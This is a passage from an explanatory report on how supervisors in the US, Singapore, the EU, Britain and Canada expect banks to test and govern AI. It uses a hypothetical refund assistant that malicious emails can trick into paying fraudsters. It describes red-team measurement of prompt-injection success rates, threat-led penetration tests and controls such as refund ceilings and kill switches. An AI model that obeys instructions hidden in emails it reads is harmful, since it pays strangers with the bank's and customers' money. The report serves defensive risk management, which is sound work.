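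The other objection is that the drafts lag behind the technology. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but in January it moved the target to the end of June. It planned to finalise all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. It placed the report on agents last in the series, although companies are already using agents. NIST says participants at the January workshop asked for more examples involving agents in the Cyber AI Profile, and it held a working session on the subject in May. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* reports that NIST also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents.

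Consultation causes some delay, and participants also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed guidelines go out of date quickly. The bank can already choose controls for the refund assistant from SP 800-53, using SAFE-AI to find the threats and NIST's explanation of least privilege to set up the assistant's account.

### Drafts and final texts in December 2026

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
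| SP 800-53, with its assessment procedures (800-53A) and baselines (800-53B) | Final |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Final |
| SP 800-218A, secure development of generative AI | Final |
| AI 100-2e2025, the taxonomy of attacks | Final |
| SAFE-AI | Published by MITRE, not a NIST text |
| AI 800-1, misuse of powerful models | Draft |
| IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, with the initial public draft still to come |
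| IR 8605 and IR 8605A, overlay method and predictive AI | Annotated outline only |
| IR 8605B, C and D, for generative AI, developers and agents | Planned |
| AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note |

At the start of December, the newest item listed on NIST's project page for the overlays was the January outline. Vendors therefore have no finished overlay to comply with, and a bank should ask any vendor that advertises compliance with "NIST's AI overlays" which document and controls it means.

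## 2023 to 2026: supervisors in Singapore, the European Union and Britain

Private banks can choose whether to use NIST's overlays and other frameworks, but they must answer to their supervisors. Suppose the bank offers its refund assistant through subsidiaries in Singapore, Frankfurt and London. Its staff could send the assistant the same 1,000 malicious emails in all three cities, but each supervisor would want different evidence and could respond differently to a bad result.

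### Singapore: guidelines for every firm

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), or MAS, is the country's central bank and financial supervisor. In 2024 it reviewed how the main banks used AI. Its *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024) mentions the risk to a bank's reputation from chatbots that give customers wrong or inappropriate information. According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, MAS considered it good practice for banks to have higher-risk AI independently validated before launch. Most banks relied on peer review for lower-risk AI.

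MAS turned this work into draft guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), firms should meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk-management systems, from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6, on controls, staff and technology, by 7 October 2028. MAS had originally proposed a 12-month transition for all sections.

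MAS guidelines do not have the force of law. A firm that ignores one commits no offence, but MAS can take this into account when it judges how risky the firm is.

The bank's first task is to list its uses of AI. Under the draft, each entry covers the system's purpose, model type, data, dependencies, risk rating, validation status and responsible staff, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. The refund assistant's entry might include its approved uses (answering questions and paying refunds of up to $200), the version of the vendor's model and the manager responsible for the assistant.

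In its response to the draft, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), a trade body with about 150 member firms, warned of an "immense operational burden" if every use needed a full entry. It also asked whether several agents that run on one AI system need separate entries. Recording the model once and linking each use to it is probably the sensible approach for a bank, because staff can then find every system that needs new tests when the vendor changes the model.

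Next, the bank rates each use for *risk materiality*, meaning how much it matters if the system goes wrong. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes two ratings in the draft: inherent materiality, before any controls, and residual materiality, after them. Both cover at least three dimensions, which might look like this for the refund assistant:

- **Impact.** Without a daily ceiling, a skilled attacker could take $648,000 in a night. With one, he could take $10,000.
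- **Complexity.** The assistant runs on a large language model that the bank cannot inspect.
- **Reliance.** It pays refunds without staff approval.

The inherent rating would probably be high. The bank might rate the residual risk as medium because of the ceiling, but that rating is only as reliable as the evidence that the ceiling works. If the bank used the residual rating to decide how much testing to do, it could do the least testing on its most important controls.

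ASIFMA objected to using complexity as a main dimension for assessing risk, arguing that a simple model can do serious harm to clients while a complicated internal tool may do very little. A rule that classes every AI agent as complex therefore does not help a firm tell high-risk agents from low-risk ones. The objection is right about the size of a loss, but complexity also affects how easily staff can find a fault. They can check a ten-line scoring formula by reading it, whereas a language model needs thousands of test cases. Complexity is therefore a better guide to how to test a system than to how much its risk matters.

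### What MAS asks firms to test

Sections 5 and 6 include evaluation and testing, cybersecurity, human oversight, monitoring and change control. The amount of testing depends on the risk, so MAS expects more for a model that decides on loans than for a tool that proofreads emails. Under the draft, firms would also put AI through an independent review and a separate technology and cybersecurity review before launch.

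MAS's draft leaves a lot for the bank to decide. ASIFMA asked MAS for examples of monitoring metrics and a tighter definition of the phrase "full range of real-world conditions". It also asked whether "stress testing" meant checking a system's capacity or seeing how its behaviour changes under pressure. The bank needs both, because an assistant that answers 10,000 customers an hour without slowing down may still pay refunds to a fraudster.

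The draft also mentioned "kill switches". ASIFMA replied that they may not be feasible for some systems and asked when a firm could use a narrower control, such as a request limit or a switch for one function. For the refund assistant, a switch that disables only the refund tool would be better, because customers could still get answers. The bank should measure how long the switch takes to work. If a fraudster spread the $648,000 attack evenly over eight hours, the bank would lose $1,350 a minute, or $27,000 if the switch needed two approvals and took 20 minutes to work.

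Firms remain accountable for AI that they buy. MAS expects them to obtain adequate assurance from the supplier, judge whether the product suits its intended use, and add compensating controls where the assurance falls short, according to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A firm that still cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The bank, for example, could remove the refund tool after a bad test.

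ASIFMA asked how firms should judge whether a supplier's disclosures are "inadequate", and proposed covering only AI that a firm procures itself, not AI that suppliers use in their own work. Applying every control to every supplier with an AI feature would be impractical, but a bank should at least ask how its suppliers use AI in their own work, because a call centre that feeds customers' letters into its own AI tool can leak them as easily as the bank can.

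MAS relaxed some of its expectations after the consultation. Firms do not need a dedicated AI committee if existing bodies provide adequate oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, as in drafting emails or summarising internal meetings.

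Firms can also use a toolkit that 24 banks, insurers and other companies developed with MAS and published in March 2026. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* reports that the toolkit includes a 173-page operational handbook and case studies. American financial firms' own framework, the FS AI RMF, drew on MAS's proposals.

More guidance on agents is likely, since MAS plans to consult on it in 2027. In the meantime, the refund assistant falls under the general guidelines. On 9 October 2026 MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that firms must be able to ensure that agents stay within the user's instructions, the firm's policies and its risk limits (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). MAS and the industry have also published a white paper and open-source software for safeguards that operate while an agent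 is running.

Chia had warned the day before about dependence on AI, after ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages in early September, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局：若使用不谨慎 AI会带来一连串负面影响损害信誉*. An outage on such a platform can stop a bank's critical services if they depend on it.

### The European Union: incident reports and supplier registers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation that has applied directly to financial firms in every member state since 17 January 2025. It covers all their information and communication technology, so the refund assistant falls under it without any special provision for AI.

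After an incident, the bank has to work out whether it was "major". An incident is major if it affects critical services and exceeds at least two of the thresholds below.

| Criterion | Threshold, simplified | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | Over 10% of the service's customers, or over 100,000 | An outage of the assistant on a busy day |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or two hours' downtime for a critical or important function | Wrongful refunds that continue all weekend |
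| Geography | Two or more member states | Customers in Germany and France |
| Data | Losses that harm the business or breach its legal duties | A fraudster reads account records |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | An uncapped night of fraud |
| Reputation | For example, press coverage or repeated complaints | Customers post their statements online |

The $648,000 attack would exceed the cost threshold at any likely exchange rate. If it also lasted more than 24 hours, the bank would have to report it. With a $10,000 daily ceiling, the bank probably would not have to report a single day's losses. But firms also have to check every month for repeated incidents with the same apparent cause and assess them together over six months. Twenty days of losses at the ceiling would total $200,000, so a series of small thefts could still require a report.

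Malicious, unauthorised access to a critical service's systems that may lead to data loss counts as a major incident even if it meets no second threshold. It is debatable whether a fraudster who tricks the assistant by email has gained "access". He has not logged in to anything, but he can still obtain another customer's records, so a cautious bank would report the incident.

The bank then sends its supervisor an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final report, with the root cause, within a further month. These deadlines produce comparable figures on how quickly firms respond, but much less information on how quickly they notice incidents, because the 24 hours start only when the bank becomes aware. A bank whose assistant pays the wrong people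 for three weeks before a customer complains can still meet every deadline.

DORA also requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. Failure of such a function would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. For these contracts the register also covers important subcontractors, which helps a bank spot a cloud host that its vendors share. Supervisors collect the registers and use them to identify suppliers on which the whole financial system depends. In November 2025 the European authorities named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops language models. The authorities can inspect these suppliers directly and fine them if they refuse to cooperate.

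For critical or important functions, a bank's contract must also give it rights of access, inspection and audit. Most customers of a model vendor could not negotiate these rights by themselves, but the rights do not give the bank the skill to find a backdoor.

### Threat-led penetration tests

Firms above the smallest size have to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, using independent testers from inside or outside the firm. In addition, authorities select firms, mainly large ones, for a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This is a long, secret attack on the firm's live systems, modelled on the criminals or states most likely to target it. It proceeds in four stages:

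1. **Preparation.** A small group of staff agrees the scope with the authority and keeps the test secret from the firm's defenders.
2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside provider studies who might attack the firm, and proposes scenarios.
3. **Attack.** Red-teamers try to carry out the scenarios for at least 12 weeks.
4. **Closure.** The attackers and defenders write reports and replay the attack together. The firm then submits a plan to correct the weaknesses, and the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements.

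The largest euro-area banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers. If a supplier is in scope, the firm has to make sure it takes part. Several firms can share one test where separate tests might disrupt the supplier's other customers. This partly addresses model vendors' complaint that they cannot support a separate audit for each customer.

Payments are usually a critical function, though refunds may not be, and the assistant is a way into the payment system. Testers who know this could start by emailing the assistant and see how far into the payment system they can get. Twelve weeks is also four times as long as the public contest of late 2025.

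The testers follow a few scenarios in depth, and might report that they obtained a refund on the ninth day and nobody noticed until the thirtieth. This is excellent evidence about detection and response, but one campaign gives no usable estimate of how often such emails work, so the bank still needs its 1,000 emails to measure the attack success rate. The test has no pass mark. A firm that the testers break into has not broken the law, but it may face penalties under national law if it does not fix the weaknesses they found.

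*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European banking regulators are now scrutinising AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. This scrutiny does not create a separate test for agents, so the bank has to fit its assistant into the procedures above.

### The European Union: Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but not detecting financial fraud. Paying a refund is not classed as high-risk, so the bank's main duty for the assistant is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the bank let the assistant decide who gets an overdraft, the high-risk rules would apply.

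Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means withstanding errors, faults and unexpected inputs, for example through backup systems. For cybersecurity, developers must, where appropriate, protect against poisoned data or models, evasion, and attacks on confidentiality. They must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

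Suppose the bank buys a credit-scoring model with a declared AUC of 0.78, meaning that in 78% of pairs the model gives a borrower who repays a better score than one who defaults. Among its own customers, the bank finds an AUC of 0.70. The bank must monitor the system according to the instructions, and if it has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk, it must inform the vendor and suspend use. But Article 15 does not specify whether 0.78 was adequate or how many forged applications the model should resist.

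Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282, and another on accuracy and robustness. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Following the standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably find it easier than proving compliance some other way.

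EU lawmakers moved the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. From then on, developers of credit-scoring systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Britain: principles for model risk

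Britain left the EU before either law was passed and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It covers British banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so a small London subsidiary might fall outside it.

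The PRA set out five principles: identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently, and limit the harm when they fall short. Much of this resembles SR 11-7, the American guidance of 2011, but the PRA's definition of a model is wider and includes qualitative outputs. The refund assistant's written replies, which left its status unclear in the United States, would therefore probably not prevent it from counting as a model in Britain.

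The bank then puts the assistant in a tier according to its materiality and complexity. Validators outside the development team test it before launch and again at intervals that depend on the tier. If the bank rents the model, it has to satisfy itself that the vendor's validation meets the bank's standards, and check the model's performance using results from its own use. If validators find that 1.2% of malicious emails produce a refund, the PRA sets no threshold to compare this with. The bank can restrict the assistant's use, add staff approval or record a temporary exception that a manager must review.

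Firms name a senior manager who is responsible for model risk, and under Britain's accountability regime the authorities can act against that manager personally. Banks also assess themselves against the principles at least once a year. If the PRA is dissatisfied, it can order an independent review at the bank's expense or require the bank to hold more capital.

Britain's financial authorities have so far chosen to apply existing rules to AI. In 2024 the PRA set out how its model-risk principles apply to AI, and in 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, said that it did not plan extra AI rules. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might come to rely on the same few AI providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened. It asked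 for AI-specific stress tests, and for practical guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority by the end of 2026.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions took a similar approach in Guideline E-23 on model risk, issued in final form in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI methods. Firms keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and match the depth of review and monitoring to the rating. Unlike SS1/23, the guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

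### Binding rules or principles

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What happens with the refund assistant | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS guidelines | Final but not law; apply in two phases, October 2027 and October 2028 | The bank rates it and tests it in proportion | Add controls, or limit, suspend or replace it |
| DORA | Law, in application | Yearly tests if it supports a critical function; possibly an attack by outsiders every three years | Report major incidents within hours and correct weaknesses |
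| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 | Nothing, unless it assesses creditworthiness | Correct or withdraw the system; possible fines |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations, in effect | Independent validation, repeated according to its tier | Restrict its use; the PRA can intervene |
| E-23 | Final guideline, takes effect May 2027 | Review and monitoring according to its risk rating | The firm limits its use; the supervisor can intervene |

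Binding rules make it harder for a bank to avoid an inconvenient result. Under Singapore's guidelines, the team that wants to launch the assistant could persuade the bank to rate it as medium risk and give it lighter testing. Under DORA, the team can't change the €100,000 threshold. Binding rules also help banks negotiate with vendors, because a vendor that wants European banks as customers for critical functions has to accept their audit rights. And since firms report incidents against the same criteria, supervisors can combine the reports.

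Supporters of a principles-based approach argue that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write good detailed rules. The infrastructure guidance in the MAS draft mentioned particular kinds of processor, and ASIFMA replied that such references would soon be out of date. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has said a principles-based approach helps firms apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore.

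Firms that want flexibility also want to know what will satisfy the supervisor. In its response, ASIFMA asked what counted as "materially dependent" on AI, but cautioned against definitions or thresholds that might limit firms' own judgement. Its members disagreed even about optional templates, because a template can become a requirement. Principles therefore leave part of the dispute to the examination, when a bank may first learn that its tests were inadequate.

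Singapore's technology-risk notice, which is binding on banks, allows a critical system no more than four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. It also requires a bank to tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore about a serious incident within an hour of discovering it. Supervisors can set a limit on downtime because an hour of it means nearly the same thing at every bank. Attack success rates are harder to compare because they depend on who wrote the attack emails and what counted as success, so a legal maximum of 1% would encourage banks to test their systems against weak attackers.

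Article 15 had the opposite problem, because lawmakers made security compulsory before anyone had agreed how to measure it and then had to postpone the duty. Supervisors could avoid both problems by making banks report their test conditions and leaving the pass mark to judgement. A bank could still decide that 1.2% was acceptable for $200 refunds, but it would have to show its supervisor how it obtained the figure.

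## February 2026: 230 control objectives for financial firms

In February 2026, American financial firms gained the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which expands the AI RMF's 72 subcategories into 230 control objectives for banks, insurers and investment firms. The framework gives a bank an orderly way to show a supervisor the evidence behind its figures.

### How the framework was made

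The Treasury used the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group to bring together two existing bodies: a committee of federal and state financial regulators and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which represents the industry. In *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, the department promised six resources, aimed particularly at small and mid-sized firms, and said they would focus on practical implementation "rather than prescriptive requirements".

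The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, published the framework. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells services for applying it, reports in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) that more than 100 financial organisations took part, from community banks to multinational institutions. Persistent's *The AI Governance Debt* gives the number as 108. NIST also took part, and the drafters drew on SR 11-7, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

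The control objectives are only partly federal guidance, though some writers call them that. The Treasury released the text, but an industry body published it, so financial firms helped write objectives that their own auditors may use.

Writers also disagree about the release date, but the evidence points to 19 February. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) gives that date, a Thursday, and American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* also names Thursday. Leung (2026) and Ripple Treasury's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF)* both give 1 March, but ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) had already reported the release on 23 February. The Treasury announced the initiative on 18 February, and the Cyber Risk Institute's own document is dated 9 February.

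The Treasury released an AI Lexicon on the same day. It defines AI terms, drawing on industry standards and government sources, so that lawyers, engineers, managers and supervisors use them the same way. This matters in contracts. If the bank's vendor must report every "incident", the bank may think the word covers an email that tricks the assistant into making a payment, while the vendor thinks it covers only a break-in to its own computers.

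### The four parts

The FS AI RMF consists of four documents that a firm uses together:

- **The AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire** helps the firm judge how far it already relies on AI.
- **The Risk and Control Matrix** lists the 230 control objectives, the risks they address and the stages at which they apply.
- **The Guidebook** explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix.
- **The Control Objective Reference Guide** gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective.

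The 230 control objectives come with 1,150 sample controls and 920 examples of evidence. The examples are optional, and KPMG warns that copying them does not guarantee that a firm will satisfy an auditor or a regulator.

The matrix keeps NIST's four functions, with 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Measure contains 31% of NIST's subcategories but only 26% of the objectives, so the drafters expanded it proportionally less than the other three functions combined.

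### How the adoption stage sets the workload

The questionnaire covers six subjects: business impact, governance, deployment model, use of third-party AI, the organisation's goals, and data sensitivity. For each stage, the firm compares its practice with six statements. According to FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), the firm starts with the most advanced stage and works down, stopping at the first where any statement fits. The firm then takes on all the objectives for that stage, including those from earlier stages.

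| Stage | Typical use of AI, simplified | Objectives | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | No part in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no sensitive data and no contact with customers | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Drives some outcomes, but not critical decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Works autonomously in critical functions or with sensitive data | 230 | 37 |

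The refund assistant reads account records and pays refunds without staff approval, so it probably puts the bank in the Embedded stage. One matching statement is enough to place a firm in a stage, and the stage applies to the whole organisation. A small bank that uses AI for nothing else could face all 230 objectives because of this one assistant. If it removed the refund tool and kept the assistant only for answering questions, it might drop to the Evolving stage, which has 193 objectives. Under Singapore's guidelines, by contrast, a firm rates each use separately.

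The choice of stage also leaves room for judgement. FTI Consulting imagines a bank with a customer-facing chatbot and ChatGPT for all its staff, and treats Minimal and Evolving as the two plausible answers. Under KPMG's description, a chatbot that talks to customers rules out Minimal. The two stages differ by 67 objectives, and the people filling in the questionnaire would often have to meet them. FTI Consulting advises firms in doubt to choose the later stage, because a firm that underestimates its use of AI may leave out controls it needs.

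To answer the questionnaire, the bank has to know where it uses AI, including tools that employees adopted without permission. But compiling that inventory is one of the objectives (GV-1.6), so the bank should make a rough list first, choose a stage, and then improve the list.

### From a subcategory to a piece of evidence

Each objective has an identifier that extends NIST's numbering. GV is the Govern function, GV-6 the category on third parties, GV-6.1 a subcategory and GV-6.1.1 the first control objective under it. The matrix links each objective to a risk statement, which firms may reword to fit their own list of risks. The objective below is from the matrix, as *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Braswell, 2026) summarises it. The risk statement, control and evidence are examples for the refund assistant.

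1. **Subcategory.** Under GOVERN 6.1, the organisation has policies and procedures for the AI risks that third parties bring.
2. **Risk statement.** The bank rents a model that is easy to attack because nobody examined the vendor before signing.
3. **Control objective.** Under GV-6.1.1, the organisation establishes processes for evaluating and selecting third-party AI, with criteria that cover security, privacy, due diligence and contracting.
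4. **Control.** The purchasing team cannot sign a contract until a security reviewer has approved the vendor.
5. **Evidence.** The bank keeps the completed review, dated before the contract, with a list of the questions that the vendor did not answer.

The bank could carry out all five steps and still choose a weak model. GV-6.1.1 covers how the bank chooses, and a reviewer could approve a vendor based only on its marketing material.

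Privacy follows the same pattern. Under MS-2.10.1, the organisation makes an initial examination of the privacy risks, documents the results, and sets up ways to manage incidents such as data breaches. The bank's risk statement might be that the assistant shows one customer another's records. The control could be a test with invented customers before launch, and the evidence could be the test report. The bank would have examined and documented the risk whether the assistant opened the wrong file in 2% of attempts or in 20%.

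MS-2.10.1 in the FS AI RMF is easy to confuse with MS-2.10-001 in NIST's Generative AI Profile, under which red-teamers try to extract training data and personal information. An employee who mixes them up could file a written examination when the bank had intended an attack test.

Under MS-2.10.3, the organisation establishes procedures for tracking consent and handling people's requests about their data. If a customer withdraws permission for the bank to use her letters, the bank's control might be to delete them from its archive, and the evidence might be a log showing that it did so within ten days. But if the bank has already fine-tuned the assistant on those letters, deleting the originals doesn't change the model. The procedure would need a further step, such as retraining the model without her letters by a set date.

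Information integrity is harder to trace through the matrix because each objective's main label is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and information integrity is not among them. A bank has to look under related labels, such as "valid and reliable" or "accountable and transparent". The Generative AI Profile provides a more direct starting point with an action reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MS-4.2-001*: run regular adversarial tests, including attempts to defeat the techniques that establish where content came from. For the refund assistant, the risk would be that it accepts a forged receipt. The bank's objective would be to pay only on genuine receipts, its control would be to check receipts with the shop, and its evidence would be a record of those checks.

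### Where a number becomes a decision

Security starts from MEASURE 2.7, which calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. The bank's red team sent 1,000 malicious emails and obtained 12 refunds. Except for the subcategory, the wording in the table is an example for this bank.

| Step | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Subcategory | MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience |
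| Risk statement | A stranger's email makes the assistant pay a refund that the bank does not owe |
| Control objective | The bank knows how well the assistant resists hidden instructions and responds to weaknesses |
| Control | The red team sends 1,000 malicious emails before launch and after every change of model |
| Evidence | A signed report: 12 refunds, or 1.2%, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 2.1% |

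An assessor could accept this evidence and close the file whatever the success rate, so the number has not changed anything yet.

A measurement leads to a decision when someone compares it with a limit and has to act on the result. The limit has to come from the Govern function. Under GOVERN 1.3, NIST expects an organisation to have procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. Suppose the bank's risk committee decides that the assistant may pay refunds without staff approval only if its attack success rate is below 2%. At a rate of 2%, 50 malicious emails a day would lead to an average of one wrongful refund a day, for an average daily loss of at most $200.

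Even this rule is ambiguous, because the measured rate of 1.2% is below the limit but the top of the range, 2.1%, is above it. A manager who wants to keep the refund tool will use the first figure, and a cautious validator will use the second. Using the top of the range is better because it discourages small tests. If only the measured rate counted, a team that sent 100 emails and obtained one refund would pass at 1%, although the true rate could be above 5%. If the red team obtained 24 refunds from 2,000 emails, the measured rate would still be 1.2%, but the top of the range would fall to about 1.8%, and the assistant would pass on either reading.

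The committee should therefore choose the figure before anyone sees the result and write the consequence into the control. The control might say, "If the top of the range is 2% or more, staff approve every refund until a new test passes." An assessor can check this by entering an invented bad result in a copy of the system to see whether the approval step switches on, and can also look at what happened after the last real failure.

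A control like that is expensive to follow, because approving every refund would take about 21 full-time employees. The manager who pays for them should therefore not decide whether the test counts. The $10,000 daily ceiling should also stay in place.

### Evidence that a control exists and evidence that it works

Auditors have long distinguished between a control a company has designed and one that operates as intended. The distinction matters even more with AI, because a control can operate as intended and still fail to stop an attack. A policy, a screenshot or a signature shows that a control exists. To learn whether it works, a bank needs an observation that would have been different if the control had failed.

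| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Daily ceiling on refunds | Screenshot of the setting | In a copy of the system, testers try to pay out $10,200 and the software stops at $10,000 |
| Review of the vendor before signing | Completed review form | Share of the vendor's security claims that the bank's own tests confirm |
| Consent procedure | Written procedure and log of requests | Testers withdraw consent for 50 invented customers and count those whose letters reach the next training set |
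| Check on receipts | Contract with the supplier of the detector | Share of planted forgeries caught, and of genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
| Red-teaming | Signed test report | Share of successful attacks found after launch that the test had already covered |

The right-hand column takes more resources to fill in. KPMG says firms should weigh the value of evidence against the resources needed to produce it. A bank could reasonably test the ceiling every week and the consent procedure twice a year.

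Outcomes can also be misleading. If the bank records no wrongful refunds for three months, its controls may be excellent, or no fraudster may have tried to get one. For rare events, an auditor may learn more from records showing that staff tested the controls and fixed the faults than from three months without an incident.

### Documents or measured results

Braswell and FTI Consulting together describe 16 of the 230 objectives individually. These 16 are grouped below by what they require a firm to do.

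| What the firm has to do | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Write or share a document, or set up a procedure | 11 | Acceptable use policy (GV-1.2.3), incident response procedures (MG-4.1.6) |
| Examine or review something, with no stated measure | 3 | Privacy risks (MS-2.10.1), suppliers' contract compliance (MG-3.1.5) |
| Do something that normally produces figures | 2 | Performance monitoring in production (MS-2.4.1), service-level agreements with vendors (GV-6.2.3) |
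| Reach a stated result, such as a maximum error rate | 0 | |

The 16 objectives are a small, unrepresentative sample. Braswell, a lawyer, chose objectives that legal counsel can help with, which favours policies and contracts, and FTI Consulting chose those relevant to its imaginary bank. Only three come from Measure, which has 59. The other Measure objectives probably include more testing, so the sample's 69% share of paperwork may not hold for the whole matrix. Still, neither of the two sampled objectives that normally produce figures has a required value in these summaries. For example, the bank would have a service-level agreement whether the vendor promised that its model would be available 99.9% of the time or 95%.

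Many of the documents are also necessary. Staff who discover an attack at 3 a.m. need to know who may switch off the refund tool, and a written procedure is the obvious place to find out. Measuring how long they take to switch it off would show whether the procedure works.

### Arguments for and against

The strongest argument for the framework is that it gives firms a common structure. A bank, its auditor and its vendor can all refer to GV-6.1.1 and mean the same objective, whereas each might mean something different by "vendor due diligence". Comparing two vendors' answers to the same objective is also quicker than comparing their security brochures. Firms that already use NIST's framework can keep its functions and numbering, and those with model-risk or supplier-management teams will have done some of the work. In its example of an imaginary chatbot, FTI Consulting found that the bank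 probably already had versions of the relevant controls.

Josh Magri, the Cyber Risk Institute's chief executive, called the framework essential for "both community and multinational institutions", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*. A firm in the Initial stage has a manageable 21 objectives, but the next stage has 126, and a firm's stage depends on how it uses AI, not on how many employees it has. Leung agrees that 230 is a lot and advises teams to concentrate on the controls that match their uses of AI. If each objective took one working day a year to check and document, an Embedded bank would need 230 days, about a full year's work for one employee. A large bank could easily absorb that work, but it would take up half the capacity of a credit union with a team of two.

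That employee would also have less time for testing. A small bank with the refund assistant should probably begin with the few objectives that limit its losses, such as those on access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response, and record when it will address the rest. The framework doesn't require firms to adopt all the objectives at once. FTI Consulting considers the exercise a large effort that needs executive support, but it also advises firms on such work and so benefits if firms find it difficult.

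The third argument is that the examples of evidence give an internal auditor something definite to request and show an examiner who is new to AI how a bank arrived at its controls. Critics reply that a bank will supply whatever requested evidence is easiest to produce. If that is a signed policy, its file will look complete whether the assistant resists 99% of attacks or 19%. The criticism is fair, but the bank can avoid the problem by choosing better evidence, such as attack success rates, which the framework does not rule out.

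The lack of thresholds is harder to defend here than in NIST's framework, because the Cyber Risk Institute was writing for one industry and more than 100 of its firms took part. A single limit for every firm would still be a mistake, because an attack success rate that is tolerable for $200 refunds could be disastrous for wire transfers. But the group could have agreed on a standard way to report attack tests, which NIST's framework also lacks. Banks could then have compared their results while keeping different limits.

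### What voluntary use means in practice

The FS AI RMF creates no legal obligations, so a bank can ignore it, adopt part of it or use another framework. It is not a certification scheme, and KPMG notes that it is not a risk assessment. A vendor's "alignment guide", such as the one Ripple Treasury has published for its AI product, describes how the product's features relate to the objectives, so a bank should still ask for the test results.

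ZwillGen calls the framework "soft law" and expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations even where no regulator adopts it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that state regulators look to such guidance to learn what good practice is, while federal oversight may be less aggressive. Federal supervisors decide how their examiners use the evidence, and they were revising their own guidance that year.

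FTI Consulting warns that a firm's choice of stage may affect its exposure to litigation as well as supervision. If the bank had recorded itself as Minimal while its assistant was paying refunds on its own, a customer's lawyer could use that record against it after a loss. The bank should therefore write down why it chose its stage and which uses of AI it considered, and reconsider the choice whenever it gives an assistant a new tool.

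## 2026: incidents and the measurement of resilience

A bank whose red team got 12 refunds from 1,000 malicious emails knows roughly how often such an attack succeeds, but not yet how long a real fraud would go unnoticed or how the bank would pay honest customers while the assistant was switched off. These are questions of resilience, the ability to keep working through trouble and recover from it. Many measures of resilience are lengths of time, so they depend on when timing starts and stops.

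| Measure | How a bank obtains it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
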